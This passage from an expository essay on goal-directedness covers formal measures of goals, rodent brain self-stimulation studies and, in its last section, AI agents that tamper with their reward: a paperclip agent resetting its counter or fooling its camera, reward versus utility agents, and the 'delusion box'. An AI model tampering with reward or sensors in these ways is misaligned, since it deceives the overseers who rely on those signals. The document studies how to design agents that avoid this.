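*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) also starts from Dennett, but it compares the goal with pure chance instead of with a mechanism. To calculate its measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness, the observer picks a utility function that the agent might be maximising. For each possible average level of success, the observer then works out the most random behaviour that would achieve it. This gives a range of models, from hopeless to perfect, that assume nothing about the agent except how well it does. The score is how much better the best of these models predicts the agent's actual behaviour than random guessing does.

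For a single choice between *n* options, the score is the highest value that any of the models *q* achieves for

the average of [ln *q*(option chosen) − ln(1/*n*)]

Suppose again that one of two levers delivers current, and give current a utility of 1 and no current a utility of 0. The models are then imaginary rats that press the live lever with probability

*q* = e<sup>β</sup> / (e<sup>β</sup> + 1)

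where β measures how reliably the rat goes for the current. If β is 0, it presses at random, and as β grows, it almost always presses the live lever. For a real rat that presses the live lever 90 percent of the time, the best model has a *q* of 0.9, which means that β is ln 9, or about 2.2. The score is

0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.529 − 0.161 = 0.368

or about 0.37 nats per choice. A nat is a unit of information based on natural logarithms, equal to about 1.44 bits. A model that is too confident does worse. If *q* is 0.99, the result is only 0.22, because the occasional wrong press counts heavily against it.

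A rat that always presses the live lever scores ln(1/0.5), or 0.69, and one that chooses at random scores 0, since no model can predict it better than chance. MacDermott and colleagues prove that these are the upper and lower limits for a choice between two options. The same calculation gives the 0.19 they report for a mouse that heads toward cheese 80 percent of the time.

The score measures only the strength of the evidence that the rat's presses aren't random. A particular run of ten presses with nine on the live lever is about 40 times as likely under the 90 percent model as under random pressing, and 40 is roughly e raised to the power of ten times 0.37. A rat that avoided the current 90 percent of the time would also score 0.37. MacDermott and colleagues suggest putting a minus sign in front of such scores if this seems wrong.

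A reflex machine could get the same score as the rat. A box with a motor for each lever and a noisy switch that picks the left motor nine times out of ten would score 0.37, even though nothing in it represents current and it has no reward system, because the formula uses only the probabilities of the choices. This is also why a rat that always presses the same lever gets the maximum score here, while the method of Orseau and colleagues gives only a tie between goal and rule. That rat is much easier to predict than a random one, but its goal predicts its behavior no better than a rule does.

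The score depends heavily on which outcome the observer chooses to measure. If the outcome is the agent's own behaviour, anything that acts without randomness can get the maximum score, just as the twitching robot maximises its peculiar utility function. MacDermott and colleagues therefore let the observer measure only the effects of actions. Easy goals also score lower. In one of their simulations, an agent had to cross a windy grid to a goal beside a cliff. When they widened the goal from one square to four, the score for the best possible behaviour fell from 37.8 to 18.9, because more behaviours would have succeeded. By the same reasoning, if both levers delivered current, the rat's score for current would be zero however eagerly it pressed.

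One of their theorems bears on whether an animal is pursuing food or its own reward signal. If an agent's decisions affect one thing only by way of another, the agent scores at least as high for the intermediate thing as for the final one. Suppose a hungry rat's choices affect its reward signal only through the food it gets. The rat must then score at least as high for food as for the signal. If an experimenter replaces the food with a lever, the same holds for getting the lever down. So as long as there is only one route to the signal, the measure can't show that the rat is pursuing the signal rather than whatever produces it. If the rat could raise the signal by eating on some occasions and by pressing a lever on others, neither route would account for the whole effect of its choices on the signal, and it could score higher for the signal than for either food or the lever.

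### Is there an objective measure?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They think a score describes only how well a formal model fits a system. They begin with cases where the fit goes wrong. If there is no cheese in the maze, a mouse searching for cheese gets the same score as one wandering about. If a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it goes, the modeller's description of the outcomes determines whether the mouse counts as a collector of black holes.

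MacDermott and colleagues have a fair answer to the first case. They treat a low score as a lack of evidence for goals, which need not mean a lack of goals. For example, it is hard to tell whether a mouse wants cheese by watching it in a maze without any, but someone could put the cheese back to find out.

Rajcic and Søgaard's point about detail is harder to answer. We can always add another detail to a goal, and the behaviour we have seen so far may fit both versions. The mouse may want this piece of cheese or any cheese, and it may want to eat it now or just to stop being hungry. Similarly, the rat's pressing fits a desire for current, for whatever the current feels like, or for the end of some craving. A new experiment can separate any two of these that would lead to different behaviour, but we can always draw finer distinctions.

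They also doubt that looking inside will help, because very different mechanisms can serve the same goal. They trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained other programs to identify a network's task from its internal numbers. These programs did no better than chance. This is only weak evidence that the information was missing. Running a network on examples of both tasks would probably reveal which one it had learned, so its internal numbers must have contained that information even though the programs couldn't extract it.

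*Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* (2026) proposes a more active test, in which experimenters intervene on a system and watch what changes. The test aims to distinguish systems that only appear to have a goal from those with mechanisms that store information about the goal and keep it stable. Turning a thermostat's dial, for example, changes the temperature at which the room settles, so the dial's position stores the target. The box with the noisy switch has nothing comparable. An experimenter can make it press the other lever by changing the switch, but the switch stores only a movement, and the box will keep making that movement even when the movement no longer brings current.

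An experimenter would look for activity in the rat's brain that depends on where it expects to get current, and then alter that activity. If the rat then took unfamiliar routes to the other lever, the activity would be guiding it toward a place instead of just triggering a movement. This test could distinguish a rat from a reflex machine when both score 0.37.

Such a test answers part of Rajcic and Søgaard's argument. It could show that something stored inside the rat steers its behaviour, and other experimenters could replicate the result. But it couldn't narrow the possible descriptions of what is stored to just one. Rajcic and Søgaard imagine a mouse that learns to search for cheese but is aware only of searching for something yellow, so what it is looking for depends partly on its surroundings. The experimenter also has to decide which changes in behaviour would count as a change of goal.

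A measurement can depend on a choice and still be objective in a useful sense. A car's speed depends on what we measure it against, but once we have settled that, people who disagree about the speed can't both be right. Goal-directedness seems similar, with many more choices to settle. Rajcic and Søgaard are open to using measures of goal-directedness as practical tools if people state their assumptions, though they would rather study how goal-directed behaviour develops in simulations of many agents.

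### Beliefs from outside, goals from inside

In 1970 Conant and Ashby claimed that anything that controls a system well must be a model of that system. Braitenberg's vehicles look like counterexamples, since they manage their tasks without anything resembling a model. *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) proves a version of the claim that allows for them. It shows that whenever a system keeps things within some desired range, an observer can interpret it as having beliefs about its surroundings that it updates in response to what it senses.

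For example, suppose a thermostat has to keep a room between 19 and 21°C. Each minute, the room warms by one degree if the heater is on and cools by one degree if it is off. The thermostat turns the heater off at 21°C, turns it on at 19°C and otherwise leaves it as it is. Once this cycle starts, the heater is on only when the room is at 19 or 20°C, and off only when it is at 20 or 21°C. An observer can therefore interpret "on" as the thermostat's belief that the room is at 19 or 20°C, and "off" as its belief that the room is at 20 or 21°C.

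These beliefs change as they should. If the heater is on and the room is at 19 or 20, a minute later the room must be at 20 or 21. If the sensor then reads 21, the thermostat switches to "off", which fits a room at 21. If it reads 20, the thermostat stays "on". The "on" belief still includes 19, which the thermostat could have ruled out, but the theorem allows for this kind of forgetting.

The observer supplies the thermostat's goal by choosing the desired range, so the theorem doesn't show that the thermostat has one. The beliefs that the theorem attributes to a system may also be trivial. The theorem applies to a doorstop because it keeps a door open, but a doorstop has only one state and can have only one unchanging belief. Virgo and colleagues contrast it with a detective, whose beliefs change with each clue and affect where the detective looks next. They think the observer's choices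 are unavoidable, but that the patterns that make an interpretation possible are real features of the system.

*On Goal-Models* (Ngo, 2026) instead starts with what is inside the agent. A goal-model is the same kind of thing as a world model, except that it represents how the agent wants the world to be. Ngo contrasts this with a utility function, which scores every possible state of the world, but usually on only a few simple features. An architect may have a detailed picture of the perfect cathedral, including how its parts fit together, and know which change would bring the building closer to it, but have no idea how to score two bad cathedrals or whether to accept a gamble between them.

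A goal-model can guide behaviour much as a target guides a rocket, which corrects its course without calculating how bad it would be to miss by various distances. This is the feedback account with a picture inside the agent supplying the target. Ngo admits that this kind of steering works best when the goal is close. A high-school student who wants to run a large company can't steer toward that directly and has to choose between plans. Ngo suggests that such choices may depend on another steering process, in which people adjust their lives to match an idea of who they are.

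Ngo calls the proposal inchoate and says it is unclear what a world model is, so we can't yet use the proposal to determine which creatures have goal-models. Its advantage is that it explains how a goal could be in the entity without being a number or a rule. For instance, the alchemist's idea of the philosopher's stone could be a goal-model even though no stone exists.

### Wireheads that are easy to predict

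Dennett begins by attributing the usual desires, such as food, comfort and survival. These lead to bad predictions about a rat that passes up food for current. Dennett says we need a special story before we attribute a bizarre or harmful desire, and the electrode provides one. Once we add a desire for current, the rat is much easier to predict than an ordinary rat, which might next eat, sleep, groom or explore.

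"It wants current" predicts thousands of presses an hour, but so does "it presses the lever". The more monotonous the behaviour, the less the goal adds to the prediction, so constant pressing does not make the wirehead a better example of a creature with a goal. The goal starts to improve predictions if the rat reaches the current by different routes, such as following a light from lever to lever or taking a tunnel when the passage is blocked.

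A person addicted to electrical brain stimulation might sell the furniture, learn to rewire a socket and lie to a doctor. A desire for stimulation would predict all of these actions, but no short rule about bodily movements would. For Dennett, and on any measure that rewards short descriptions, this addict has an unusually clear goal. Most people's goals may be less clear because they want many things that conflict. This clarity reflects how well the desire explains what the addict does, not how much the addict cares about the stimulation.

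When stimulation is constant, attributing a goal to the wirehead barely helps predict what he will do. We can say that Owen Jennison will remain in the armchair because he wants to stay plugged in, but the same reasoning applied to the lectern. If nothing Jennison does can affect the current, he scores zero on MacDermott and colleagues' measure. Virgo and colleagues' theorem lets an observer attribute beliefs about the supply to him, but if these never have to change for the current to continue, they are as trivial as the doorstop's. If the supply were threatened, the observer would have Jennison's response to predict.

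The agent that has edited itself to assign 100 to every outcome is different, because we know its utility function. Someone could open the agent up and find the function stored there, perhaps well protected against change. But knowing the function doesn't help us predict what the agent will do, and the agent's score is again zero. A stored utility function therefore shows that an agent has a goal only if it favours some outcomes over others.

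Ngo's view allows for differences that these measures can't detect. Two people under constant current might sit equally still while one pictures a world in which the current never stops and the other pictures a cathedral. The picture of the cathedral would be a goal-model if it could still guide action, for example by getting the person out of the chair during a power cut. If it could no longer affect anything the person did, it would be hard to distinguish from a memory of having had a goal.

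## Is a self-stimulating animal pursuing a goal? The laboratory evidence

Psychologists who study animals judge whether an action is goal-directed by what controls it, which is a stricter standard than successful prediction. The action must meet two conditions, which *Translational studies of goal-directed action as a framework for classifying deficits* credits to Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine. The animal must know what the action causes, and it must act because of what that result is worth to it now. For example, someone who knows that a switch turns on a lamp doesn't use it at noon, because they don't need the light. *The why, what, where, when and how of goal-directed choice* adds that the animal must select its action using an outcome representation, an inner state that stands for the desired result.

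Theorists include desire in their accounts of goal-directed action because knowledge is not enough. *GOALIATH* notes that Heyes and Dickinson stressed the role of desire, and suggests why it matters. Braitenberg's simpler vehicles should react to the same conditions in the same way every time, but a person may pass the same bakery on two mornings and go in only when hungry.

An action that fails these conditions may be a habit, a learned response that a situation triggers regardless of the outcome's current value. Someone who reaches for the light switch during a power cut is acting from habit, though the same movement was goal-directed the night before.

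### Telling an action from a habit

In an outcome devaluation test, the experimenter makes an outcome less attractive and sees whether the animal stops working for it. Mannella, Gurney and Baldassarre (2013), in *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals*, describe a typical version. A rat learns to press a lever for food pellets and to pull a chain for sugar solution. It next eats as many pellets as it likes, and is then given the lever and the chain together, with neither producing anything. A goal-directed rat presses the lever less, because it knows that the lever gives pellets and it no longer wants pellets.

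The last stage has to happen without rewards. If pellets still arrived, the rat could eat one after each press, find it unappealing and gradually press less, without having known that pressing produced pellets. With no pellets to eat, it has to combine what it learned at the lever, that pressing produces pellets, with what it learned at the food bowl, that the pellets are now unappealing.

Contingency degradation changes the connection between the action and the result instead. Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025), in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, use the standard measure of this connection:

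ΔP = P(outcome if the animal acts) − P(outcome if it does not)

Suppose pressing a lever brings food 60 percent of the time and food never arrives without a press. ΔP is then 0.6. If food also arrives 60 percent of the time without a press, ΔP is 0 and pressing is wasted effort. If food arrives 90 percent of the time without a press, ΔP is −0.3, so pressing makes food less likely. A schedule on which pressing prevents or delays the reward is called an omission schedule. A goal-directed animal should stop pressing when ΔP is zero or negative, while an animal with a strong habit should keep pressing for some time.

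In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, Manusky, Green and colleagues (2026) used both kinds of test on 27 mice that pressed a lever for a chocolate or vanilla drink. Some mice had two days of practice on the final schedule, and others, the overtrained mice, had seven. After filling up on the flavour they worked for, the briefly trained mice pressed much less than after filling up on the other one. The overtrained mice pressed about equally either way. They also kept pressing more than the briefly trained mice when the drink came free every 20 seconds and each press restarted the wait. When the experimenters silenced the dorsolateral striatum, a brain region involved in habits, the overtrained mice became sensitive to both changes again.

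So an animal can start pressing a lever in pursuit of a goal and later continue out of habit, while its pressing looks the same throughout. Whether a self-stimulating rat is pursuing a goal could therefore depend on how long it has been pressing the lever.

### Mice that pay more for the same amount

In *Operant Self-Stimulation of Dopamine Neurons in the Substantia Nigra*, Rossi, Sukharnikova and colleagues (2013) tested whether self-stimulating mice adjust in this way. They used a virus to make certain dopamine-releasing neurons in the midbrain sensitive to light, then ran optical fibres into the brain. Dopamine is a chemical messenger with a large role in movement, learning and motivation. One lever switched on a laser for five seconds at 50 pulses a second, and another did nothing. Eight mice with light-sensitive neurons learned to press the working lever, although they were not hungry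 and had never pressed a lever for anything else. Four control mice, whose neurons did not respond to the light, failed to learn this. When the experimenters swapped the levers' functions for three of the mice, those mice switched to the lever that now worked.

Four mice then had to press three times for each stimulation, and later five times. They pressed more, and the number of stimulations they received in an hour did not detectably change. When the requirement went back to one press, they pressed less. Rossi and colleagues suggest that the mice were controlling their rate of stimulation, much as a thermostat runs the heating for longer in cold weather.

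However, a simpler rule could produce the same figures. The levers retracted each time a mouse earned a stimulation. A mouse that visited the lever at a steady rate and pressed until it retracted would press once per visit when a stimulation required one press, and five times when it required five. Its total number of stimulations would stay the same even though nothing in the mouse kept track of it. Two other results fit the thermostat poorly. The mice pressed less when the laser gave only one pulse a second, whereas a thermostat keeps a weak heater on for longer. They also soon pressed less when each stimulation required five more presses than the last. That looks more like weighing a reward against the effort it takes than holding a quantity steady.

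The mice also pressed less when pressing no longer produced stimulation. In one session with six mice, the levers retracted as usual but the laser stayed off. Pressing dropped immediately and recovered when the laser came back on. Since the levers had moved all along, the mice had not been pressing just to make them move. Four mice were then put on an omission schedule, in which stimulation came every ten seconds as long as they left the lever alone, and a press delayed it by 15 seconds. All four pressed less over three daily sessions.

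This is evidence of a goal because the pressing depended on what it produced. A fixed rule such as "press whenever the lever is there" would have kept the mice pressing. But the mice changed their behaviour while experiencing the new consequences, so they may have relearned a response instead of using knowledge of its result. Each press that produced nothing could have weakened the link between seeing the lever and pressing it, until seeing the lever no longer triggered a press. That process doesn't require the mice to represent the outcome, and it would eventually end a habit too.

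The speed of the change seems to count against gradual relearning, since animals usually take longer to stop working for food. Yet the mice stopped pressing faster when they got no stimulation than when it came free and pressing delayed it. Rossi and colleagues suggest that stimulation may encourage some pressing even when it does not follow a press, though they add that nobody has a convincing explanation for the difference. If recent stimulation keeps up the desire for more, the mice in the session without any may have stopped because their desire faded, rather than because they had learned that the lever no longer worked.

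A devaluation test would help to separate these possibilities, but the usual way of devaluing a reward, letting the animal have its fill beforehand, fails here. When Rossi and colleagues gave the mice a second hour at the lever about five minutes after the first, the mice pressed as much as before.

### What a sound brings to mind

In *Cognitive representations of intracranial self-stimulation of midbrain dopamine neurons* (2024), Millard, Hoang and colleagues avoided the relearning problem in another way. They used a transfer test, which shows whether a signal for a reward affects an action the animal has never performed while that signal was present.

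Before any levers were introduced, eleven rats with light-sensitive dopamine neurons heard two sounds, a series of clicks and white noise. They received occasional sugar pellets during one sound and one-second bursts of stimulation during the other. Six rats received stimulation at 20 pulses a second (20 Hz), which roughly matches the brief bursts these neurons produce when an animal gets an unexpected reward. The other five received it at 50 Hz, which is faster than normal.

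Over the next eight days, with the sounds off, the rats learned to press one lever for pellets and another for stimulation. At first every press delivered a reward. Later a reward took about five presses on average, and then about ten. Both groups kept working for pellets, and the 50 Hz rats kept working for stimulation as well. The 20 Hz rats had pressed for stimulation when every press delivered it, but they did not keep up when it took more presses.

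In the test, both levers were available and neither produced anything. After eight minutes, the experimenters began to play the sounds. If a sound only excites a rat in a general way, the rat should press both levers more, but if the sound brings a particular reward to mind, the rat should favour the lever that used to produce that reward. The rat had never pressed either lever while hearing the sounds, so it could not be repeating a response it had learned to make to them, and only the reward connected a sound to a lever.

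The 50 Hz rats favoured the stimulation lever when they heard the stimulation sound and the pellet lever when they heard the pellet sound. The two effects were about equally strong. In the 20 Hz group, the pellet sound had its usual effect, but the stimulation sound did not increase pressing on either lever. The groups were small, with five and six rats, but Millard and colleagues found the same lack of increase at 20 Hz in a new set of rats.

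The weaker stimulation did affect the brain. In a further experiment, nine rats learned that each of two lights predicted a different food. The experimenters then added a new sound to each light. Rats usually learn little about a sound added in this way, because the light already predicts the food. But when a burst of 20 Hz stimulation accompanied the food after one of the pairs, the rats later went to the food port more for that pair's sound than for the other. They did so less after the experimenters had made them ill following a meal of that sound's food, so they had learned which food the sound predicted. The 20 Hz stimulation had helped them learn about food without acting as a reward, although the same rats would press a lever for stimulation at 50 Hz.

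A reward signal can drive learning in an animal without being something the animal wants. At 20 Hz, the signal changed what the rats learned about the world, but they would work for it only when it took little effort. At 50 Hz, the signal itself became one of the outcomes they worked for. The timing of nerve impulses and the amount of dopamine released may explain the difference. In recordings from seven neurons, both frequencies produced a similar number of impulses over one second, but the 50 Hz pulses produced more of them near the start. In three other rats, the 50 Hz pulses also released more dopamine.

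The result also counts against the idea that a self-stimulating rat is always making a mistake about food. The 50 Hz rats could evidently tell stimulation from sugar, since the stimulation sound did not send them to the food port and specifically raised pressing on the stimulation lever.

But the transfer result is better evidence that the rats represented the outcome than that they desired it. The sound could have made a rat think of stimulation, and that thought could have triggered the press that used to go with it, even if the rat did not want the stimulation. Mannella and colleagues describe transfer as signals "energizing" an action, and they do not use it to define goal-directed behaviour. The rats' willingness to press ten times for 50 Hz suggests that they wanted it, but they were receiving the stimulation during that test, so the pressing could have been a habit.

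### Did the rats starve at the lever?

If rats pressed for stimulation until they died, it would be an unusual goal, since no other need could outweigh it. The usual scientific source for the story is *Effects of the availability of rewarding septal and hypothalamic stimulation* (Routtenberg and Lindy, 1965). According to the rest of the title, the rats were short of food and had to press a bar to get any. Accounts of the experiment usually describe one short session a day in which the rats could work for food or for stimulation.

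Under a schedule like that, stimulation uses up scarce feeding time. If a rat can feed for only one hour a day, ten minutes at the stimulation lever takes a sixth of its feeding time. If food is always available, the same ten minutes takes only 1/144 of it, and the rat can eat afterwards. A rat that loses weight on the restricted schedule may be failing to plan for the next 23 hours, which is different from preferring stimulation to life. Furlanetti and colleagues point out that other novel stresses have similar effects under such schedules, which is another reason not to attribute the whole effect to the electrode.

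In *Continuous opportunity for reinforcing brain stimulation*, Valenstein and Beer (1964) tested something closer to the popular story by letting one rat stimulate itself at any hour for 20 days. It averaged 29.2 responses a minute over the whole period, or about 840,000 in total. The experimenters ended the test, and they saw no sign that the rat was about to stop. No rat can live for 20 days without water, so this one must also have been drinking, and it very probably ate. This was only one rat, but its survival shows that unlimited access to stimulation need not be fatal.

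Hunger does not always draw a rat away from the lever, and at some electrode sites it may make the rat press more. *Identical "feeding" and "rewarding" systems in the lateral hypothalamus of rats* (*Science*, 1962) reported on electrodes in a part of the hypothalamus that controls feeding. Every animal that ate when the experimenters switched on the current also worked hard to stimulate itself, and depriving the animals of food often made them work much harder. These results fit the view that the current acts as a false sign of food better than Millard and colleagues' results do. But the electrodes were in a different place from Millard's, and the answer may depend on where the current goes.

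Hungry rats do not always choose stimulation over food. In *Brain Stimulation Reward Supports More Consistent and Accurate Rodent Decision-Making*, McMurray, Conway and Roitman (2017) kept five rats at about 90 percent of their normal weight. Up to 100 times in an hour, the rats could choose between one or two sugar pellets and half a second of electrical stimulation, which ranged from barely rewarding to strong enough to keep each rat pressing at close to its top speed. Depending on the combination, the rats preferred sugar or showed no clear preference. If anything, they chose pellets more often as the hour went on, rather than turning to stimulation once they were full.

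Olds's hungry rat made the opposite choice when it stopped for current halfway to its food. McMurray and colleagues' rats may have chosen differently because they had to wait five seconds after every choice, so taking food never meant giving up the rapid run of stimulations that a rat at an ordinary lever gets. Five rats are also too few to rule out a modest preference for the strongest current. Still, the experiment is enough to reject the claim that a hungry rat must choose stimulation whenever it is available.

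In a separate part of the study, 13 rats chose between two strengths of stimulation or between two amounts of sugar. Their preference for the larger amount of sugar weakened during the session, and they made fewer choices as they filled up. With stimulation, they kept preferring the stronger option and kept choosing at the same pace for the whole hour. So a rat may choose a pellet over stimulation in a single choice and still spend longer on stimulation than it would on pellets, because stimulation never makes it full.

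### What stimulation is worth

Peter Shizgal's laboratory in Montreal has measured how much rats will give up for stimulation. *Validation and extension of the reward-mountain model* (Breton, Mullett and colleagues, 2013) describes a version of the experiment in which a rat must hold down a lever for a certain total time, called the "price", to earn one burst of stimulation. While it holds the lever, the rat gives up the chance to groom, rest or explore. The experimenters vary the price and the pulse frequency from trial to trial and record the share of its time the rat spends working.

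Let *R* be the strength of the reward as a fraction of the most the electrode can produce, *P* the price, and *P*<sub>e</sub> the price at which the rat spends half its time working for the strongest reward. If the share of time can run from 0 to 1, the basic formula is

share of time = R<sup>a</sup> / [R<sup>a</sup> + (P/P<sub>e</sub>)<sup>a</sup>]

where *a* measures how sharply the rat responds to a better or worse bargain. As a made-up example, let *a* be 2 and *P*<sub>e</sub> be 10 seconds. For the strongest reward, the rat works 80 percent of the time when the price is 5 seconds, half the time at 10 seconds and 20 percent of the time at 20 seconds. If the reward is half as strong, it works only half the time at 5 seconds. Halving the reward has the same effect as doubling the price. On a three-dimensional graph, the results form a high plateau where stimulation is strong and cheap,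 with slopes down to a plain where it is weak or expensive. This is why the researchers call it the reward mountain.

A rat spends nearly all its time at the lever on the plateau, but divides its time between the lever and other activities on the slopes. Someone who saw only the plateau would probably call the rat an addict. Trujillo-Pisanty, Conover and colleagues (2020), in *Dopamine neurons do not constitute an obligatory stage*, found a similar mountain when rats worked for light stimulation of dopamine neurons. They also describe earlier experiments from the laboratory in which rats compared electrical stimulation with sugar solution in the mouth, and valued the two together more than either alone. The rats seem to have measured both on a common scale, as we would expect if stimulation is one goal among several.

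The formula describes how rats divide their time, but it does not establish that they work anything out. Breton and colleagues' rats could not tell how much stimulation their work would earn until they had received the first reward of a trial, so the researchers counted only the time after that. A rat might then stay at the lever because it remembers the reward and expects to get it again, or because a strong burst of stimulation stirs it to press again. The experimenters gave the rats a free burst before each trial because this helped get them working.

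Millard and colleagues' result also may not hold for Olds's rats, whose electrodes excited whatever lay near the tip. Trujillo-Pisanty and colleagues gave rats a drug that slows the removal of dopamine. In rats working for light stimulation, the drug changed both the strength of stimulation they needed and how much work they would do for it. In earlier experiments with electrical stimulation of the medial forebrain bundle, it changed only how much work they would do. They conclude that electrical stimulation does not have to go through the dopamine neurons to be rewarding, and that the two kinds of stimulation probably act through partly separate routes.

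### Pressing through shocks

Animals that seem to want stimulation equally can respond differently when it comes with punishment. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Superior colliculus modulates the compulsion in a model of addiction with foot-shock*, trained mice to poke their noses into a hole for three seconds of light stimulation to dopamine neurons. Then, for three days, every third stimulation came with a mild electric shock to the feet. Some mice soon cut back, while others went on almost as before. A statistical analysis of their behaviour divided the mice into two groups of 19.

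The persistent mice did not seem to feel less pain, since they took about as long as the other mice to react to a hot plate. They also did not work harder in a test where each stimulation required more pokes than the last, up to a possible 603. The superior colliculus, a midbrain region that helps animals detect and respond to threats, reacted less in the persistent mice during the shock sessions. When the experimenters used a drug to make this region less active in a further group, the number of persistent mice rose from 6 of 20 to 16. Making it more active in another group reduced the number from 12 of 24 to 7.

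Yang and colleagues suggest that the persistent mice were acting more from habit, because these mice had earned more stimulation even before the shocks began, which may be a sign of automatic responding. *Punishment resistance for cocaine is associated with inflexible habits in rats* reports a link between persistence and habit in animals working for a drug. But a mouse can also poke quickly and put up with shocks because it wants the stimulation. The shock test alone can't distinguish a mouse that has stopped taking account of the consequences from one that finds them acceptable. The results for the superior colliculus also leave open the possibility that the persistent mice had a goal and knew what poking did, but that the threat affected them less.

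The mice that cut back are just as hard to classify. They received the shocks where they were poking, so they too might have relearned a response instead of weighing the stimulation against the pain.

### When the test itself misleads

Researchers can mistake goal-directed behavior for habit even in a proper devaluation test, as *The evaluation of devaluation* (Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2026) shows. The paper examines experiments in which people press keys to earn snacks, eat one of the snacks until they are full, and then keep pressing for it. Some earlier researchers took this as evidence that habits had formed after a single day. But the participants knew they wouldn't have to eat the snacks immediately. They might have wanted them for later, or pressed because they were bored.

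Vázquez-Millán and colleagues therefore used money and devalued one outcome by turning it into a loss. They trained 107 students for either one day or three. Most stopped responding for the outcome that now cost them money, and the extra training made no difference. Those who carried on were more likely to have misunderstood the change. When the researchers reanalysed two of the snack experiments, they again found that seemingly habitual responding was more common among people for whom the devaluation had worked poorly.

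Molinero and colleagues tried the contingency test in three experiments, also with people. In the first, 50 students practised one response in 24 two-minute blocks and another in six. The researchers then changed the contingency so that pressing reduced the chance of a reward, with ΔP falling from 0.6 to −0.3. The students cut back on both responses by about the same amount, from roughly 0.9 presses a second to fewer than 0.4. The researchers found no effect of extra practice in the other two experiments either.

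Both criticisms are about experiments on humans, so they do not show that the tests fail in rodents, and Manusky and colleagues did find the expected change from action to habit in mice. The criticisms do give a reason not to assume that a human wirehead with a well-used button presses it from habit. However, the students had practised for only three days, and a current addict might have practised for years.

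The logic of the snack problem also applies to rats, though the findings do not. Suppose an experimenter gave a rat an hour of free stimulation to try to fill it up, then let it press a lever that no longer worked. If the rat pressed as much as ever, researchers would usually conclude that it was pressing out of habit. But Rossi and colleagues' mice and McMurray and colleagues' rats showed no sign of getting full, so the stimulation might still be worth as much to the rat as before. In that case, a goal-directed rat would press too.

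### An experiment that would help

These experiments justify saying that some self-stimulating animals are pursuing stimulation. The animals adjust to how much work stimulation requires, and at least the five rats that worked for 50 Hz had an inner state that represented stimulation in particular. The case would be much stronger if an animal stopped working for a kind of stimulation that had lost its value in another setting, but none of the experiments above tested this.

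An experimenter could test this with two electrodes in different places and a lever for each. Away from the levers, the experimenter would make the rat ill just after every stimulation through the first electrode, but never after stimulation through the second. When the rat returned to the levers with the current off, it should prefer the second electrode's lever from its first few presses if it is goal-directed. The test would have to rely on those presses, because self-stimulating animals tend to stop pressing quickly without current. A free burst of stimulation beforehand might keep the rat pressing for longer, but it would have to come through both electrodes to avoid biasing the rat towards one lever.

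A different prediction applies to a constantly stimulated wirehead, for which ΔP is zero. Suppose a rat that has learned to press a lever for current begins to receive the current continuously. If it was pressing because it knew the lever delivered current, it should stop, whereas a rat with a strong habit should go on pressing for a while even though the lever now adds nothing. Sitting still is therefore consistent with having pursued the current as a goal, but it is weak evidence, because an animal that had never cared about the current would also sit still, and so might one that the stimulation had left unable to move.

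## Artificial agents that seize their own reward signal

Experimenters have to infer from a rat's behaviour whether it wants food or electrical stimulation, but the designer of an artificial agent can write down a goal and work out what an agent with exactly that goal would do. A designer who wants paperclips could have the agent maximise the number of paperclips in the world according to its world model, the number its camera shows, or a reward signal that rises with every paperclip. These goals usually lead to the same behaviour, but not once the agent can tamper with the signal or the camera.

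### Ten paperclips or a thousand points

Suppose an agent runs a paperclip machine. A counter on the machine supplies the agent's reward, and a camera watches the floor. The agent knows exactly what each of three actions would do:

| Action | Paperclips made | Paperclips on camera | Counter |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: run the machine | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| B: reset the counter | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |
| C: hold a photograph up to the camera | 0 | 500 | 0 |

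An agent that maximises the future counter reading picks B, and one that maximises what the camera shows picks C. An agent that predicts the world each option would produce and scores it by its current standard, the number of paperclips, picks A. The three agents agree about all the facts, so none of them is deluded about what it is doing.

Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, define the agents that pick B and A formally. A reward agent chooses the action *a* with the highest value of

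Σ B(s | a) · B(r | s) · r

and a utility agent chooses the action with the highest value of

Σ B(s | a) · u(s)

Here B(s | a) is the probability the agent assigns to the action leading to state *s*, and B(r | s) is the probability it assigns to then observing reward *r*. The sums run over all possibilities. For action B, the first formula gives 1,000 and the second gives 0. Any behaviour fits some utility function, so it matters that the agent actually calculates with *u*.

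Everitt and Hutter also distinguish the inner reward, which is the true utility of the state, from the observed reward that the agent receives. A "self-delusion function" converts the inner reward into the observed one. Without tampering, the two are equal. After action B, the observed reward is always 1,000. They point out that a reward agent would enter Nozick's experience machine and a utility agent would not.

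Another action, D, rewrites the agent's scoring rule so that an empty floor counts as 1,000 paperclips. An agent that scored each future by the rule it would have in that future would choose D. An agent that scored each future by its present rule would give D a score of 0, because D makes no paperclips. In *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, Everitt, Kumar and Hutter recommend the second design, which they call "current-RF optimization" (RF is short for reward function).

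An agent that ranks outcomes and judges changes to itself by that ranking would normally refuse to edit itself to assign 100 to every outcome, because the edited agent would do nothing for the outcomes the original ranked highly. An agent that assigns 100 to every outcome is more likely to come from an accident, someone else's interference, or a design that scores each future by the rules the agent would have in that future.

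### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, asked which kinds of agent would choose to deceive themselves. Their agents are variants of AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealised agent, which considers every computable world consistent with its experience and could not run on any real computer. Ring and Orseau put a "delusion box" between the agent and the rest of the world. The agent observes everything through the box, and each of its actions includes a program for the box to run. At first the box passes everything on unchanged, but the agent can program it to output anything.

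The reinforcement-learning agent maximises the reward that arrives with its observations, so once it is confident enough that the box exists, it programs the box to report the maximum reward of 1 at every step. Let *P* be its confidence and *m* the average reward it expects to get without using the box. Using the box gives an expected reward of at least *P* per step. Leaving it alone gives at most *Pm* + (1 − *P*), even if a world without a box would always give full reward. The agent therefore starts using the box, at the latest, when *P* exceeds 1/(2 − *m*). This threshold is two thirds if *m* is 0.5 and about 91 percent if *m* is 0.9.

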